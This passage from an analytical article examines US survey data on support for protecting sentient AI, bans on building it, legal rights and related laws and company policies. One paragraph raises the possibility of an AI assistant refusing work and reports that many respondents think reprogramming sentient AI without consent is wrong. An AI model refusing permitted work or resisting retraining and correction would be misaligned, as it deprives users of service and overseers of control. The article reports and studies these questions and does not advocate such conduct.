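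Later advice is mostly about risks to humans. Anthis and colleagues advise policymakers mainly on safety, slower development and public engagement. In a policy post about the 2023 results, the Sentience Institute urged policymakers to act on public concern about AI and warned of a backlash if policies seem too lenient or too extreme. It also claimed that "the U.S. public perceives some moral obligations towards AIs already".

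The institute based this claim on three results from the 2023 supplement: 53% supported campaigns, 43% supported welfare standards, and 68% agreed that people must not make large language models suffer needlessly if the models become able to suffer. The word "already" is too strong for this evidence. The 43% is a minority, and the 68% result concerns an ability that the models may never have. Only the 53% suggests that most people already feel an obligation, and some of those respondents may have been thinking of people misusing AI.

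Anthis went further in "We Need an AI Rights Movement", a 2023 opinion article in the US political newspaper The Hill. He argued that AIs "are no longer mere tools like smartphones and electric cars" and that people cannot treat them like mindless technologies. A blogger quoted the passage in *I cannot tell if this is misguided or evil*, on Daily Kos, and replied that current systems only predict what comes next in a text or image, with no thought involved. Anthis said in an interview for *AI Sentience and the Moral Imperative*, published by AIM Research, that the institute had always focused on expanding humanity's moral circle. His call for a movement probably comes more from that mission than from any survey result.

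### From campaigns to laws

Whether most Americans would support a law to protect sentient AI depends on what the law would do. In 2023, support for specific measures ranged from 65.2% for research safeguards to 37.7% for legal rights. Support for campaigns against exploiting sentient AI was 55.8%, which is 18.1 points higher than support for legal rights. If about as many people had no opinion on legal rights as on campaigns, at least 32% of those who supported campaigns did not support legal rights (18.1 / 55.8).

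Just under half of respondents supported each of the bans on labour and medical experiments without consent. Both statements call for a "global ban", while the more popular statements mention only "safeguards" or "standards" and leave open what these would require. Those statements may be more popular partly because respondents could fill in the details themselves. A bill has to specify who must do what and what happens if they don't, and each detail could reduce support.

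Research safeguards are the safest choice for a legislator who wants the support of a majority of all adults. Among respondents with an opinion, 65.2% supported them. If 18.29% of the whole sample had no opinion, that is about 53% of the whole sample, and it stays above half unless more than 23% had no opinion. On the same assumption, support for welfare standards falls to about 47%.

Governments would have to enforce any such law, but respondents in the supplement trusted governments less than AI companies, engineers or any other part of the AI system they rated. Most still supported government regulation to slow AI development, so low trust doesn't rule out support for a law.

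### Protecting sentient AI or never building it

Many people who want to protect sentient AI also want nobody to build it. In 2023, 61.5% of people with opinions supported a ban on developing it and 55.8% supported the campaigns. These add up to 117.3%, so at least 17% must have supported both. The true overlap is probably about 34% (0.615 × 0.558), which is what we would expect if the two were unrelated, as caution and moral consideration were in 2021.

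A campaigner who cares only about preventing exploitation could consider an effective ban on sentient AI a complete success, because nobody can exploit an AI that doesn't exist. Protections matter to people who think sentient AIs could have good lives, or who expect someone to build them despite a ban.

The size of the majority for a ban depends on the survey in which the question appears. In the main survey, 61.5% agreed with a sentence supporting a ban. Shortly afterward, 69% agreed with the same sentence in the supplement, which was about AI risk. This 7.5-point difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

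Fear for humans seems to explain much of the support for bans. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used answers from the supplement to calculate average support for three bans: on sentient AI, on AI smarter than humans, and on data centres large enough to train such AI. Exposure to AI and background traits such as age, gender and politics explained 6% of the variation in support. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself raised this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. With the other predictors held constant, people who scored one point higher on perceived risk scored about 0.6 points higher on support for bans, both on seven-point scales. Support was also slightly higher among people who trusted governments more and slightly lower among those who trusted AI more.

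This analysis could not identify people who want a ban for the AI's own sake, because all four risk questions were about harm to humans and no predictor measured concern for AI. Respondents' tendency to agree with statements could also have strengthened the link between perceived risk and support for bans, since both were measured on agree–disagree scales. Bullock and colleagues did not test what predicts support for protections, such as campaigns against exploitation.

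*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) combined the 2021 and 2023 main surveys. The 2,401 respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread and answered six questions about it on a scale from 1 to 5. They expected people to exploit AIs for their labour (3.25 on average) more strongly than they expected advocacy for AI rights to be necessary (2.93). Respondents saw more need for advocacy if they attributed more mental capacities to current AI, or if they tended to see human qualities or spirits in machines. Those who felt more threatened by AI saw slightly less need.

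The survey results suggest that bans on sentient AI and protections for it appeal to somewhat different people. Those who fear AI are more likely to support bans, and those who see a mind in it are more likely to think it will need advocates. Liberals were slightly more likely to expect a need for advocacy and conservatives to support bans, although the link between conservatism and bans disappeared when the researchers accounted for perceived risk. This is only indirect evidence about campaigns, because someone can expect advocacy to be necessary without wanting to support it. If a ban passed and someone built sentient AI anyway, the ban's supporters might disagree about whether to protect it.

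### What protection might cost

The question about campaigns mentions no price, trade-off or opposing argument. In the slaughterhouse experiment, agreement with a ban fell by nearly half when the statement added that people would stop eating meat.

More detail doesn't always reduce support, though. The Sentience Institute cites a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a US think tank, that used a shorter and a more detailed question about the pace of AI development. In both versions, 72% of Americans preferred to slow it down, but the share who wanted to speed it up rose from 8% in the shorter version to 15% in the more detailed one.

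Public support for slower AI development may not carry over to protections for sentient AI. People can support slower development for their own safety, and may expect companies to bear most of the cost. Protections for AI could affect users directly, for instance if an AI assistant could refuse work or its maker had to charge more for it.

Protecting AI could also conflict with making it safe. Developers retrain, restrict and switch off AI systems partly to prevent harm to people. If the systems were sentient, some of this might count as mistreatment, and 45.2% of respondents say it is wrong to reprogram sentient AI without its consent. The AIMS surveys don't include a question that makes respondents choose between the two aims, but respondents would probably favor safety, since far more of them consider AI safety a leading social issue than say the same of AI welfare.

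In a future wave, researchers could tell randomly chosen groups that the protections would make AI services 5%, 20% or 50% more expensive, then see at which increase a majority no longer supports them.

### Hypothetical beings and present systems

If safeguards impose only a small burden, legislators and companies don't need a public willing to make large sacrifices for them. A company could study whether its models show signs of suffering, or a research funder could require a welfare review for some experiments, with little effect on users. Among people with an opinion, more sympathise with sentient AI than don't, so such steps carry little political risk, and they could prevent harm if some AI turns out to be sentient.

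Governments may also have reason to act early. Pauketat and colleagues cite evidence that laws make people more likely to follow and enforce social norms. They worry that laws written now on the assumption that no AI will ever deserve moral status could make the exclusion of AI harder to reverse. Policies that include AI, if governments introduce them cautiously, might instead help people get used to the idea of moral consideration for systems that deserve it.

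The main objection is that the public has expressed sympathy for a hypothetical being. In the main survey, 16% of respondents in 2021 and 18% in 2023 thought that some existing AI was sentient. The Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, a 2023 press release, puts that year's figure at 20% and reports that only 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient. For respondents who didn't think any existing AI was sentient, the campaigns question was about machines that might never exist. The 55.8% figure therefore doesn't measure support for protecting today's chatbots.

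This objection is convincing for laws about current systems. It is weaker against a law that would apply only if good evidence of sentience appeared, because that is much closer to the case respondents considered. Such a law would need a test for when the evidence was good enough, and there is no agreed one. Voluntary measures by companies are easier to justify, since a company doesn't need a public mandate to take a cheap precaution.

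### Laws, companies and campaigners

Legislators, companies and campaigners have generally justified their positions on AI welfare without relying on AIMS or other opinion surveys. Idaho and Utah have laws against legal personhood for AI. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on the California Law Review's website, state legislators there define legal personhood in terms of genetics. That definition would exclude any AI, even one that could suffer. The article considers a different theory, under which current AI does not qualify for personhood but future AI might if it developed morally relevant interests or if recognising its personhood would benefit society.

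The Idaho and Utah laws are probably in line with national opinion on rights, since 62% of people with an opinion did not support legal rights even for sentient AI. The laws don't necessarily conflict with majority support for welfare standards, because cruelty laws already protect animals without making them legal persons. A law declaring that AI can never be sentient would be further from public opinion, since only about a quarter of AIMS respondents think AI sentience is impossible.

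State legislators can't use AIMS to find out what their own voters think. Idaho and Utah together have less than 2% of the US population, so a typical wave would include only about 20 people from the two states.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken some voluntary steps. Slashdot's *Is 'AI Welfare' the New Frontier In Ethics?* reported that the researcher Fish joined the company in September 2024 to develop guidelines on AI welfare for Anthropic and other companies. "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", a report Fish had co-authored, argued that there is "substantial uncertainty" about whether AI systems are or will be conscious, and that people therefore need to understand AI welfare better. In 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare to protect. Public sympathy makes safeguards that need few resources,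 like this one, easier to adopt, although Anthropic's reason for it was uncertainty about the models themselves.

In an editorial against debating legal rights for AI, The Guardian argued that treating AI as human helps technology companies' share prices, and that people should direct their empathy to "worthier causes".

At least one group, the AI Rights Institute, already argues publicly for AI rights, but its reasons differ from those in the survey. Its newsletter article *Google DeepMind Says ...We're Not Crazy?* calls the question of sentience "a red herring" and presents rights as a practical way to live with capable AI systems. The article refers to Anthis as an ethicist with related concerns but doesn't base its argument for rights on his survey. Someone who told the survey they support campaigns against exploiting sentient AI because it could suffer might have no interest in a campaign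 for rights that apply whether or not an AI can suffer.
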